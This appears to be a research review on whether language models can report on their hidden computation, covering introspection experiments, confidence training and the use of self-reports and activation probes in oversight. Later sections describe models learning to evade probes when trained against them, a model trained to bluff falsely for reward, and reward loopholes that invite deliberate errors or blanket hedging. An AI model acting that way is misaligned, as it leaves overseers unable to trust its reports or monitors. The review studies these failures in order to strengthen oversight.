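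The failure with three options is surprising, since a model could identify the instruction by reading the prompt. This suggests that the models had trouble with the task itself, so their failure is weak evidence about whether they can introspect. The researchers conclude only that success in the original version doesn't show that a model is monitoring its activations. They couldn't run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outside researchers can't alter those models' activations.

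A general sense that something is unusual could still help a model notice mistakes. The model could warn the user without identifying whether a strange state came from the prompt, an experimenter or its own error. But it would miss any error that didn't trigger that sense.

### Eight models that could not report a change

In August 2026, Ferrara published a study of eight open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. It included over 78,000 measurements and used questions from 12 benchmarks. Ferrara altered part of a model's internal state, for example by scaling its activations at one layer, then asked the model whether its computation had changed and how confident it was in that answer. Ferrara also asked where the change was and what kind it was. In the main test, the model received these questions before it had written anything, so it had no output of its own to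 inspect.

Each alteration had a matching sham trial on the same benchmark question. Ferrara also made random changes to test whether models responded to the particular alteration or to any disturbance. Other studies match random changes by size, but a random change usually disrupts the output less than a meaningful one of the same size. Ferrara therefore tried to make the random changes affect the output as much as the alterations did. This worked well for Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral-7B, the random change had about 40% more effect than the alteration, and for the other six models, Ferrara controlled only the size of the random change.

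No model tested could reliably tell an alteration from a sham trial. The most precise result comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, where the AUROC was 0.5007 (0.5 is chance). Ferrara calculated that the true advantage over guessing is less than 0.15 percentage points.

| Result | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a change after an alteration | 0% | 95% |
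| Reported a change in a sham trial | 0% | 90% |
| AUROC of reports in the larger test | 0.5005 | 0.5011 |
| Accuracy of a probe at the altered layer | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Errors by probes at layers 20 and 24, in 48 test cases each | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show why sham trials are necessary. Mistral reported a change after 95% of alterations, but it also reported one nearly as often when nothing had changed.

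The probes show that information about the alteration was available inside both models. They detected the alteration at layer 16, where Ferrara made it, and were 100% accurate at two later layers, closer to where the model forms its answer. Researchers have found the same contrast between activations and reports when models make errors, but here nobody could predict the alteration from the difficulty of the question.

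The evidence for the other six models is weaker because each had only 10 to 88 usable pairs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B began its replies with a chain of thought and often ran out of space before answering, so its results don't measure silent reports. In a broader test on three models, Ferrara altered attention heads and other components at six depths and again found no clear detection (AUROC 0.5036).

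Some models reported random changes more often than targeted ones. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, reported a change on 58% of trials with a random change and 30% of trials with a targeted one. For GLM-4-9B, the rates were 38% and 7%. Ferrara interprets this as a response to general disturbance, which fits the view that models, when they detect anything, detect that their state is unusual.

### Confidence that fell while the answer stayed the same

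In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" in every trial with a readable reply, 94 in which its internal states had been altered and 96 sham trials in which they had not. But it was less confident in that answer after an alteration, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.86 in sham trials. Its confidence distinguished the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647.

This suggests that a confidence rating can contain a signal that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show, much as the logit lens revealed a "yes" that Pearson-Vogel's model didn't output. The evidence is limited because Ferrara picked the largest of eight results without correcting for multiple comparisons. GLM-4-9B showed a weaker effect in the same direction (AUROC 0.571), and the other models showed none.

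An alteration might also lower the model's confidence without the model noticing anything, by directly disturbing the process that produces its confidence ratings. The model would then give lower ratings on any question. Asking it to rate its confidence in simple facts during the same alterations would help distinguish these explanations.

### What a fine-tuned model could do

A negative result could also mean that the test is too insensitive to register a correct report. To check this, Ferrara trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report one kind of alteration, in which a random pattern replaced the activations at the first three tokens. After training on 400 such patterns, the model correctly reported the alteration for all 100 new patterns in the test and gave no false alarms in 100 sham trials.

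The test can therefore detect a successful report, and a model of this size can learn to give one. Ferrara concludes that the untrained models lack a path from their internal states to their words. Training provided such a path for one kind of change in one layer, which is much narrower than a general ability to monitor silent computation. Other researchers have also trained models to report injected concepts.

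Ferrara's results don't necessarily contradict the positive ones. Ferrara tested smaller models than most of the other studies did, and scaled a layer's activations rather than adding a recognisable concept. The models also always gave their most probable reply, so a model whose probability of "yes" rose from 0.2% to 0.3%, as in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' plain condition, would have answered "no" every time.

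### A re-analysis across many models

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026), published by Eleos AI Research, brings this research together by running existing versions of concept injection on a wide range of models. It tests how far explanations that don't involve introspection can account for the results, and examines how correct reports relate to models' tendency to deny that they have mental states.

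Shiller calls the overall results "fairly messy". Other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which weakens the case that models introspect but doesn't settle the question. The most promising candidates are models that only their developers can test in this way. Shiller argues that because simpler explanations can account for similar behaviour in open models, these developers now need to show that their own models are different.

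In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected changes to their internal states about 20% of the time, with no false alarms. This is one of the stronger results, but Lindsey's controls don't include Singh and colleagues' manipulated prompts or Lederman and Mahowald's questions about hands and other models. Running these on Claude would show whether its reports depend on the same general sensitivity. Lindsey also acknowledges that the mechanism could be shallow and specialised, and that the experiments don't directly show a model representing its own state.

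### What this implies about ordinary mistakes

In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post about their paper, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that if models can detect injected concepts, they can presumably also access their naturally occurring activations. This is plausible, but to notice a mistake, a model also has to recognise that what it has accessed is wrong.

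The open-model studies suggest that models mainly detect unusual states without identifying their content. If so, the ability to detect an injected concept, which is out of place in the conversation, would help least with errors like the mistaken product of 48, because such a number is not unusual in a multiplication problem.

Some ordinary failures may be easier to sense. When a model recalls two facts but fails to combine them, its activations might weakly favour several answers instead of strongly favouring one. A model that can detect unusual internal states might also detect this pattern, though none of these experiments tested that.

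A disturbance can also leave the answer right, so anyone using a model's warnings to find wrong answers would need to know how often the reported disturbances change its answers.

A model's failure to detect alterations is also only limited evidence that it can't detect its own mistakes. Models are unlikely to encounter altered activations in ordinary training, so they are unlikely to learn to report them. They do encounter wrong answers, and a model can judge a finished answer without any record of how it produced it, as Gemma did when it rejected some of its own trivia answers. Ferrara therefore warns that the results are only indirect evidence about ordinary computation. The results are still a reason not to assume that a model can describe what happened inside it just because the information is there.

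Researchers could make the alteration more like a mistake. While a model works out 6 × 7 − 5, they could replace its internal pattern for 42 with the pattern for 48 from another multiplication. In a control trial, they would replace it with the pattern for 42 from another problem. Both trials would use the same kind of edit, but only the first would make the calculation wrong. A model that detects the edit itself would lose confidence in both trials, while one that detects the error would lose confidence only in the first.

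Such swaps are hard to do with numbers, and Anthropic's researchers found that they often failed. It may be easier to start with factual steps. When the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model made it answer 6, but they didn't measure whether its confidence in that answer fell.

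## Can models be trained to flag unreliable hidden reasoning?

Ferrara trained a model to report one kind of alteration that it had missed before training. Ordinary mistakes are more varied, and researchers have to find them before they can train a model to report them. They usually have a model answer many questions silently, score each answer against a key, and train the model to predict its scores. If this works, the model will state low confidence when its silent answer is likely to be wrong.

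### Why honest confidence earns the best score

The last step is to grade the predictions, often with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
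| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest answer, 70%, has the lowest average penalty. The same is true for any chance p of being right and any stated confidence q, because the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p, so the average penalty is lowest there. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training would push it to exaggerate its confidence.

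The Brier score also rewards a model for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the model could do this perfectly, its average penalty would fall from 0.21 to zero. But it can lower its penalty by basing its confidence on anything that predicts errors, including its own activations or the topic of the question.

### What ten models learned

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models use when they learn to predict their own accuracy. They gave ten small open models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without a chain of thought. The researchers read the probability of each option from a single pass and defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option.

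They then trained a copy of each model, with a probe on its last layer, to predict that accuracy from the question and its options. The copy could no longer answer questions, so it was a separate forecaster of the original's performance. It made its forecast before seeing any answer, so the forecast is more like a feeling of knowing than like noticing a mistake.

The test questions came from topics the forecaster hadn't trained on. After training on 18 medical subjects, for example, it had to predict accuracy in ophthalmology, physiology and skin conditions. Training raised the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy from almost none (0.04) to 0.73.

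This comparison may overstate the effect of training, because the first figure comes from percentages that the models wrote and the second comes from the probe. Probes often find information that is missing from models' stated confidence, so part of the rise may come from the change in how confidence was measured.

The researchers also measured output consistency, or how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not that option is right. The formula is 1 − H / log M, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right, but 0.01 if another option is right.

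The table shows how closely trained confidence followed each measure for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model's confidence was high both when it reliably chose the right option and on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong one. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, although its accuracy on many questions was much lower. Most of the other models showed the same pattern on medicine and science, and the opposite on arithmetic.

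Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test used multiplications by a single digit, and the training set included harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions with equally small numbers. The medical topics had less in common. When the researchers tested the arithmetic forecasters on science and medicine, the forecasters' confidence tracked consistency there too. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like those in training.

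More training didn't solve the problem. On science and medicine questions, the forecasters' confidence began to follow consistency early in training. With further training, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on new topics it still followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

The probe might simply have been reading consistency from the last layer, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer probabilities, so the researchers repeated the training with the probe in the middle of the network. Confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine. On arithmetic, it no longer followed accuracy much better than it followed consistency.

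Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition because the model uses a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model's results. On this view, the 0.99 correlation on arithmetic is the less introspective result. The forecaster may have learned, for instance, how the original model's accuracy depends on the number of digits.

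Even consistency tracking might not require privileged access. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so a forecaster built from one model might also predict how consistently another model answers. The study didn't test this.

### Why confident errors go unflagged

Suppose a model must choose the answer to 6 × 7 − 5 from 35, 37, 39 and 43. If its silent computation reliably produces 48 for 6 × 7, it might give 43 a probability of 97%. Its consistency is then 0.88, and a forecaster that follows consistency will predict that the answer is probably right. If the computation is split between 42 and 48, the model might give 37 and 43 about 49% each. Consistency then falls to 0.43, and the forecaster will predict a lower chance that the answer is right. This kind of training can therefore teach a model to flag answers it is unsure of, but not errors it makes confidently.

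Yax and colleagues argue that models may be unable to detect some of these errors themselves. Models learn from text that contains false claims, and can be as confident in a false claim as in a true one. They cite research showing that people's confidence in their visual judgements also follows the consistency of those judgements more closely than their accuracy.

This argument is stronger for facts than for calculations. If a model has learned the wrong capital for a country, the network may contain nothing that contradicts it. But a model that gets 6 × 7 wrong in one computation may get it right in another, and could then compare the two results. Training a model to predict, before it answers, whether it will be right doesn't teach it to make that comparison.

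### What other training methods reward

Training on confidence alone has a loophole. A model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence, and receive a perfect Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with a chance p of being right earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.49, while a deliberately wrong one earns nothing.

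Some proper scoring rules would still let a model score higher by giving deliberately wrong answers. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so it has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. The model could score zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting no confidence in it.

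Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, their method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy hardly changed. But the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, slightly lower than the 0.72 for the ordinarily trained model's answer probabilities. On these questions, the method therefore mainly improved calibration, not the ability to identify wrong answers. The model wrote out its reasoning and an analysis of its uncertainty, so the results are only indirect evidence about silent computation.

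*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) used short trivia questions, which models can answer without written reasoning. The researchers asked a model each question in one conversation, and in a separate conversation asked whether it knew the answer. The model earned points for the two replies together.

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
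| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

The researchers used an evolution strategy because the reward depends on two separate runs. This method creates many variants of the model by adding a little random noise to its weights, scores each one, and moves the original weights towards those of the variants that scored best.

Park and colleagues used a form of d′ to measure how well a model's "yes" and "no" separated its right answers from its wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 after training while accuracy stayed at about 42%, so the model got better at judging its answers without getting better at the task. The AUROC after training was about 0.75 for all three Qwen models. Cacioli found a similar AUROC for the output probabilities of other small models on trivia without such training. The training may therefore have taught models to state information already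 in their output probabilities.

To test whether the models relied on familiar topics, Park and colleagues taught one model facts about invented events, then trained its self-reports only on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Ordinary knowledge about which topics are hard couldn't explain this rise, but the researchers had taught the model only half of the question-and-answer pairs. If the test covered both halves, the model could have done well by recognising the questions it had seen.

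In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly rewarded models for stating confidence that matched the consistency of their answers. The model answers a question several times and gives each sentence a confidence rating. If about 60% of the other answers agree with a sentence, its rating should be about 60%, whether or not the sentence is true.

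The model then predicts how well its ratings match. If its ratings are better than average for that question, the answer's weight in training is multiplied by 1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)², so a more accurate prediction gives the answer more weight. For example, if the model predicts a match of 0.9 and the actual match is 0.7, Z is 0.96, which almost doubles the answer's weight.

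Training on 2,000 trivia questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score for this match across ten sets of questions from 0.60 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same main rewards raised it to 0.77. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.54 to 0.83, compared with 0.51 after ordinary reinforcement learning. This good transfer fits the study by Yax and colleagues, in which consistency was also the signal that carried over to new topics. But by this standard, a model that always makes the same mistake should state high confidence in it.

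In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) tried to make a model's confidence before it answers as good as its confidence afterward. A probe uses the model's activations after it answers to estimate whether the answer is right. A second predictor learns to reproduce that estimate from the activations before the answer. Once trained, it needs only the question. The table gives the average AUROC for five open models.

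| Domain | Probe before the answer | Trained early predictor | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The early predictor improved most on logic and least on mathematics. It also beat ordinary early probes on new sets of questions from the same domain, but did much worse across domains.

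The methods differ in what they treat as the right confidence, and this affects how far the results transfer.

| Study | What confidence should match | Was the reasoning silent? | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yax and colleagues | Probability of the correct option | Yes | Follows accuracy on similar questions and consistency on others |
| Damani and colleagues | Whether the answer is right | No, written | Gap between confidence and accuracy rises from 0.03 to 0.21 on six other sets |
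| Park and colleagues | Whether a separate answer is right | Probably, on short trivia | Improves on invented facts and on prompts that allow "I don't know" |
| Liu and colleagues | Agreement among repeated answers | Partly written | Match of at least 0.8 on all ten sets |
| Kale | A later probe's estimate | Reads only the question, before the model writes an answer | Good within a domain, much worse across domains |

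### Training models to report interventions

Another approach is to train models to report changes that researchers make to their activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report injected concepts. Half of the training trials contained an injection, and a quarter contained one along with a prompt that suggested a different concept. The rest contained random noise or no change.

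The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it hadn't seen in training, up from 7.9% before training. It named the right concept in 71.2% of trials. None of the seven models reported an injection when the researchers had changed nothing.

Detection depended heavily on the direction of the injected pattern. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built patterns for the same concepts in other ways, all the same size. The model detected 64 to 96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training patterns, but at most 9% of the others. It also ignored random noise 94% of the time, as it had learned to do in training. The model had therefore learned to recognise a particular kind of pattern, not to sense that something was wrong. A calculation that mistakenly gave 48 instead of 42 would probably not produce that kind of pattern.

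The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, though the Qwen models lost less. Learning to detect interventions didn't help the models resist them. When the researchers pushed five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the untrained ones. This is partly because strong interventions made the untrained models produce garbled text, while the trained models still gave fluent wrong answers.

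Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, showed a model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one. They avoided yes-or-no questions because injections can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. In Llama 3.1 8B, injections shifted the model towards "yes" almost equally when it was asked about injected thoughts and when it was asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

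A Llama model with one billion parameters chose the right sentence 9.6% of the time before training, when it was guessing, and 60.6% of the time after training at many different layers. Training at only one layer gave 28.2%, and training with random patterns gave 14.9%.

Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Average accuracy on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%. The model reached 100% at the best combination of layer and strength, so the skill transferred in some settings but not others.

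### Learning which topics are hard, and hedging everywhere

The model in the earlier example gets 95 of 100 short multiplications right and 30 of 100 long ones. If it states its overall success rate, 62.5%, every time, its average Brier penalty is 0.234. If it knows which kind is harder and states 95% for the short ones and 30% for the long ones, the penalty falls by almost half, to 0.129.

Training will tend to produce this kind of shortcut because the length of a question is easy to detect. To discourage it, researchers could train a second forecaster that sees only the text of the question, and reward the model only for outperforming it. They could also train the model on several attempts at the same question, some right and some wrong, because knowing the topic doesn't help tell those attempts apart.

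A model can also learn to hedge on everything. In Park and colleagues' reward scheme, saying "I don't know" always earns 1 point, while claiming to know earns 2 points multiplied by the chance of being right, so the model should claim to know only when that chance is above 50%. If the chance is below 50% on every question, the best strategy is to always say "I don't know", which doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

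Even when a model does distinguish between questions, someone who discards every answer it flags can lose many correct ones and still keep a substantial number of errors. After training, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 36% of the questions it said it couldn't answer, and wrong on 27% of those it said it could.

### What labels for fidelity would require

If researchers use an answer key to train a model's confidence, they reward the model for being confident whenever its answer is correct, whether it calculated soundly, made errors that canceled out, or remembered the answer.

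Multiple-choice questions make this worse. Suppose a model carries out the hidden steps correctly on 60% of questions and otherwise guesses at random among four options. It will get another 10% right by luck, for a total of 70%. Training against the answer key then teaches it to report 70% confidence on average, although it carries out the hidden steps correctly only 60% of the time.

Researchers could instead label fidelity, but they would have to trace the hidden steps of each attempt, which would take a lot of work for thousands of training examples. Tools such as the logit lens also miss many intermediate values even when the model's answer is right. Treating every undetected value as a failed step would teach the model to doubt many sound calculations.

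Planting errors would take less work. Researchers could use the swap proposed earlier, which replaces the model's internal 42 with 48, together with its control, which keeps the value at 42. If the question is whether 6 × 7 − 5 is greater than 30, the answer is "yes" either way, so checking the answers wouldn't distinguish the two runs. But the researchers know which run contains a wrong step and could label it as unreliable.

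The control should stop the model from learning to flag every edit, but the model might still learn to flag only the swaps it saw in training. Researchers would therefore need to vary the numbers, operations and layers, and then test the model on mistakes that nobody planted. The test would require careful labelling of those mistakes, but far fewer of them than a training set would.

The closest existing work is *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which trained models to describe, among other things, how changing particular activations would change the output. The training labels were the measured results of those changes. Models learned to explain their own internals better than other models could. Singh and colleagues object that this isn't evidence of introspection, because a model already works in its own internal format, while another model first has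 to learn to translate it. A model trained this way could give useful warnings whether or not they count as introspection.

Training the model that does the calculation may also change its hidden steps, in which case researchers would have to label them again. Yax and colleagues avoided this by training a separate copy, but the copy was given only the question. To flag a mistake in a particular run, it would also need the original's activations from that run.

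## How far can oversight rely on what models say about their hidden reasoning?

People who oversee a model can use its reports about itself in three ways. When the model reports doubt about an answer, they can send that answer to a person or to longer reasoning (routing). They can ask the model how it reached an answer (auditing). They can also ask it whether anything has gone wrong inside it, regardless of what it answered.

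| Use | What the report must track | Is a good guess about difficulty enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Whether the answer is right | Often, since hard questions produce more errors |
| Auditing | Whether the required hidden steps took place | No |
| Asking about internal trouble | The state of the network, even when the answer is right | No |

If a model reaches a right answer through errors that cancel out, its reported confidence in that answer is good enough for routing but misleading in an audit of its reasoning.

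Even when a model writes out its steps, its stated confidence seldom reveals that it reached a right answer through a faulty step. In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025) had a Llama model solve school mathematics problems in writing, with a calculator. It got the right answer despite a faulty step on 60 of 879 problems. Its stated confidence flagged 5% of these cases when it rated the whole solution and none when it rated each step. A copy of the model trained to grade the steps caught 60%, but silent computation leaves no steps to grade. Asking for a written explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because Anthropic found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that reasoning models often use a hint without mentioning it.

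Models' reports of internal trouble have the weakest support. The eight open models Ferrara tested couldn't reliably report alterations to their activations, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported about 20% of such alterations in the best conditions.

### How much do flags help?

Gemma 3 27B's verdicts on its own trivia answers, described earlier, show what routing can achieve. Gemma gave these answers silently and got 75.5% of them right. It then rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. For 1,000 answers, this gives:

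| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 78 | 167 | 245 |
| Right | 15 | 740 | 755 |
| Total | 93 | 907 | 1,000 |

About 84% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers, so checking the flagged ones finds errors much more efficiently than checking at random. But 18% of unflagged answers are also wrong, so a user who trusted all of them would be only slightly safer than one who ignored the flags.

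The usefulness of the flags changes when errors are rare. The next table holds Gemma's detection rates fixed and varies only its error rate.

| Share of answers wrong | Wrong answers flagged per 1,000 | Right answers flagged per 1,000 | Flags that are correct | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5% | 78 | 15 | 84% | 18.4% |
| 5% | 16 | 19 | 46% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 3 | 20 | 14% | 0.7% |

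At a 1% error rate, six out of seven flags are false alarms. A flagged answer is still 14 times as likely to be wrong as an average one, so checking it may be worthwhile if errors have serious consequences. But reviewers may grow used to false alarms and stop looking closely.

Real detection rates would probably change too. A model that is rarely wrong may be confident in most of the errors it still makes, and rates measured on one task may not hold on another. Gemma's verdicts, for example, were much less reliable when the task was to judge how two sentences were related.

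Gemma misses so many errors partly because it leans towards "Y" when asked whether an answer is correct. Kumaran and colleagues measured a d′ of 1.67 for these verdicts. Under the standard model behind d′, a neutral threshold would let Gemma catch about 80% of its errors and wrongly flag about 20% of its right answers. Of 1,000 answers, it would flag 196 wrong ones and 152 right ones, and only about 8% of the answers it didn't flag would be wrong. An overseer would have nearly four times as many answers to check as now. To set such a threshold, the overseer needs the probabilities of "Y" and "N", or a prompt that makes the model more critical.

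### The metacognitive harness

A model can also do the extra checking itself. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* that models don't consistently reason for longer when their confidence is low. The researchers therefore built a "metacognitive harness", a program that uses a model's ratings to decide whether the model should try again.

1. Before solving a problem, the model rates from 0 to 1 whether it knows how to solve it. The prompt forbids any working, so this rating should come from silent computation.
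2. The model solves the problem in writing and rates how likely its answer is to be right.
3. A small classifier, fitted to the model's results on 100 other problems, combines the two ratings and decides whether to accept the answer.
4. If the model has to try again, it sees its earlier answers, its ratings and the reasons for them. It doesn't see its earlier working, which might lead it into the same mistake.
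5. When there are several attempts, a separate step compares them without seeing the ratings and picks one.

On 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, the harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. It made 2.4 attempts per question on average and cost $0.78 per question, compared with $0.29 for a single attempt. Making four attempts at every question and combining them gave 53.7% accuracy and cost $1.42 per question.

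It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the ratings. On 100 questions, a single attempt got 44% right, the harness got 47%, and assigning the same number of retries at random got 45.7%. With so few questions, the 1.3-point difference between the harness and random retries could easily be chance.

The gains came from questions on which Sonnet had low or medium confidence. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% in the low group and from 36% to 55% in the medium group, but fell slightly in the high group, from 67% to 64%. About a third of the high-confidence first answers were wrong, and the harness did not reduce that share.

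The ratings also varied far more between problems than between attempts at the same problem (standard deviations of 0.270 and 0.048). They helped to identify hard problems but did little to show which attempt had gone wrong. Sonnet was the only one of nine models whose ratings met all the researchers' standards for accuracy and calibration, so this kind of routing may not work with other models.

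### Asking a model or reading its activations

Asking a model for its confidence takes a few extra tokens and works through an ordinary chat interface. A probe needs access to the activations, which outside users of commercial models usually don't have. With that access, running a probe takes little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes did as well as small language models at monitoring conversations, while using orders of magnitude less computation. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to judge whether a model had properly corrected its factual errors. This cost about 90 times less per correction than their original grader, a large model with web search.

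The main expense can be the labelled examples. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) gives a formula for probes that stop an AI agent early when its task is likely to fail. The number of tasks needed to recover the initial cost is

N = C_data / (s × C − C_mon),

where C_data is the cost of collecting data and fitting the probe, C is the average cost of a task, s is the share of that cost the probe saves, and C_mon is the cost of monitoring one task. Suppose an average task costs 1 unit, the data cost 2,000, the probe saves 20% and monitoring costs 0.01. The probe then pays for itself after about 10,500 tasks. If monitoring costs more than it saves, it never does.

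Probes that read a model's activations often give better confidence estimates than the model itself states. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), predictions that a model gave a 93% chance came true only 70% of the time, while a probe's estimates stayed close to the true rates. Mavi and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.62 for stated confidence and 0.61 to 0.92 for activations. Their trained grader, which read only the text, did better than the activations on both tasks when it scored each step. The models in both studies wrote replies of some length, so the probes may have done well partly by using the visible text.

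A probe trained on one task may fail on another. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a probe on trivia that stayed well calibrated on three other sets of factual questions. On competition mathematics, the probe could still rank answers, but its percentages were no longer accurate. Transfer also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when applied to new sets of questions. Probes on a Gemma and a Qwen model lost all of that advantage.

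Probes also miss some errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) studied written reasoning and found that a probe missed errors caused by a lack of ability more often than near misses. When a problem is far beyond a model's ability, the model may therefore sound confident and the probe may also fail to detect the error.

### What happens if training rewards a clean reading?

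Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects a mistaken 48 in its computation of 6 × 7. Training might teach the model to compute 42, or it might change how the model represents 48 so that the probe no longer detects it.

Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, studied this problem using unwanted behaviour such as cheating on programming tasks. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a probe in reinforcement learning. In the first, the probe's score only lowers the reward for an output, which changes what the model tends to write. In the second, training also traces the score back through the network and adjusts the activations that produced it.

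The original probe stayed largely reliable with the first method but became much less reliable with the second, even though the model cheated less. A new linear probe could usually find the information again, so in most cases it had moved rather than disappeared. *The Obfuscation Atlas* similarly found that training against a deception detector can produce either honest or evasive models. A strong enough penalty, together with a strong limit on how far the model may change, favoured honesty.

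One precaution is to read the score from a frozen copy of the original model, as Prasad and colleagues did. The model in training then can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, though it can still learn to write text that misleads the probe.

### Unable to report or unwilling to report

A model that doesn't flag an error may have no signal that anything is wrong, or it may have the signal but not report it. Failing to report it doesn't imply an intent to deceive, since training may have rewarded confident answers. The two cases look the same from the outside but need different remedies.

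A model that can't detect its errors needs a new source of information. Bertolazzi and colleagues provided one by copying a result from a later layer back to an earlier one. A second attempt, written reasoning or an outside checker could also help. Rewarding the model for honesty wouldn't give it the missing information, and might only teach it to hedge on difficult topics.

An unwilling model already has the information, so more computation won't help if its training still rewards it for not reporting. Developers have to change what they reward. Ferrara's models fall between the two cases, because their activations contained the information but the models apparently couldn't use it in their reports.

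Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, deliberately trained a model to stop reporting something it could detect. They gave a three-billion-parameter Qwen model logic puzzles that asked whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. The model gave its verdict before it wrote any proof, so it had to reach the verdict silently. Answering "derivable" earned a reward even without a valid proof, while answering "underivable" earned one only if the model also correctly listed everything that did follow.

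Before this training, the model's list was correct in 77% of attempts. If both rewards are 1, honestly answering "underivable" earns 0.77 on average, while falsely answering "derivable" always earns 1. Under rewards like these, the model came to call most or all of the underivable puzzles derivable.

A probe fitted before the training still separated the two kinds of puzzle in all ten models that ended this way, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. However, the scores had shifted so far that the probe's original cutoff misclassified 55 to 98% of the underivable puzzles. The probe, like the model, would have misled an overseer who kept using that cutoff. Because the probe detected a fact about the puzzle, this is evidence of unreported knowledge, not of a model sensing a fault in its own computation.

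The remedy here was to reward honest attempts more than bluffs. Across seven settings, including finding bugs in programs, no model ended up mostly bluffing if honest attempts had received more reward on average at the start. But when honest attempts to report a bug received three times the reward of a bluff, two models called about half of all correct programs buggy. Rewarding a model heavily for reporting trouble in its own computation could likewise produce many false alarms.

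### Training models to confess

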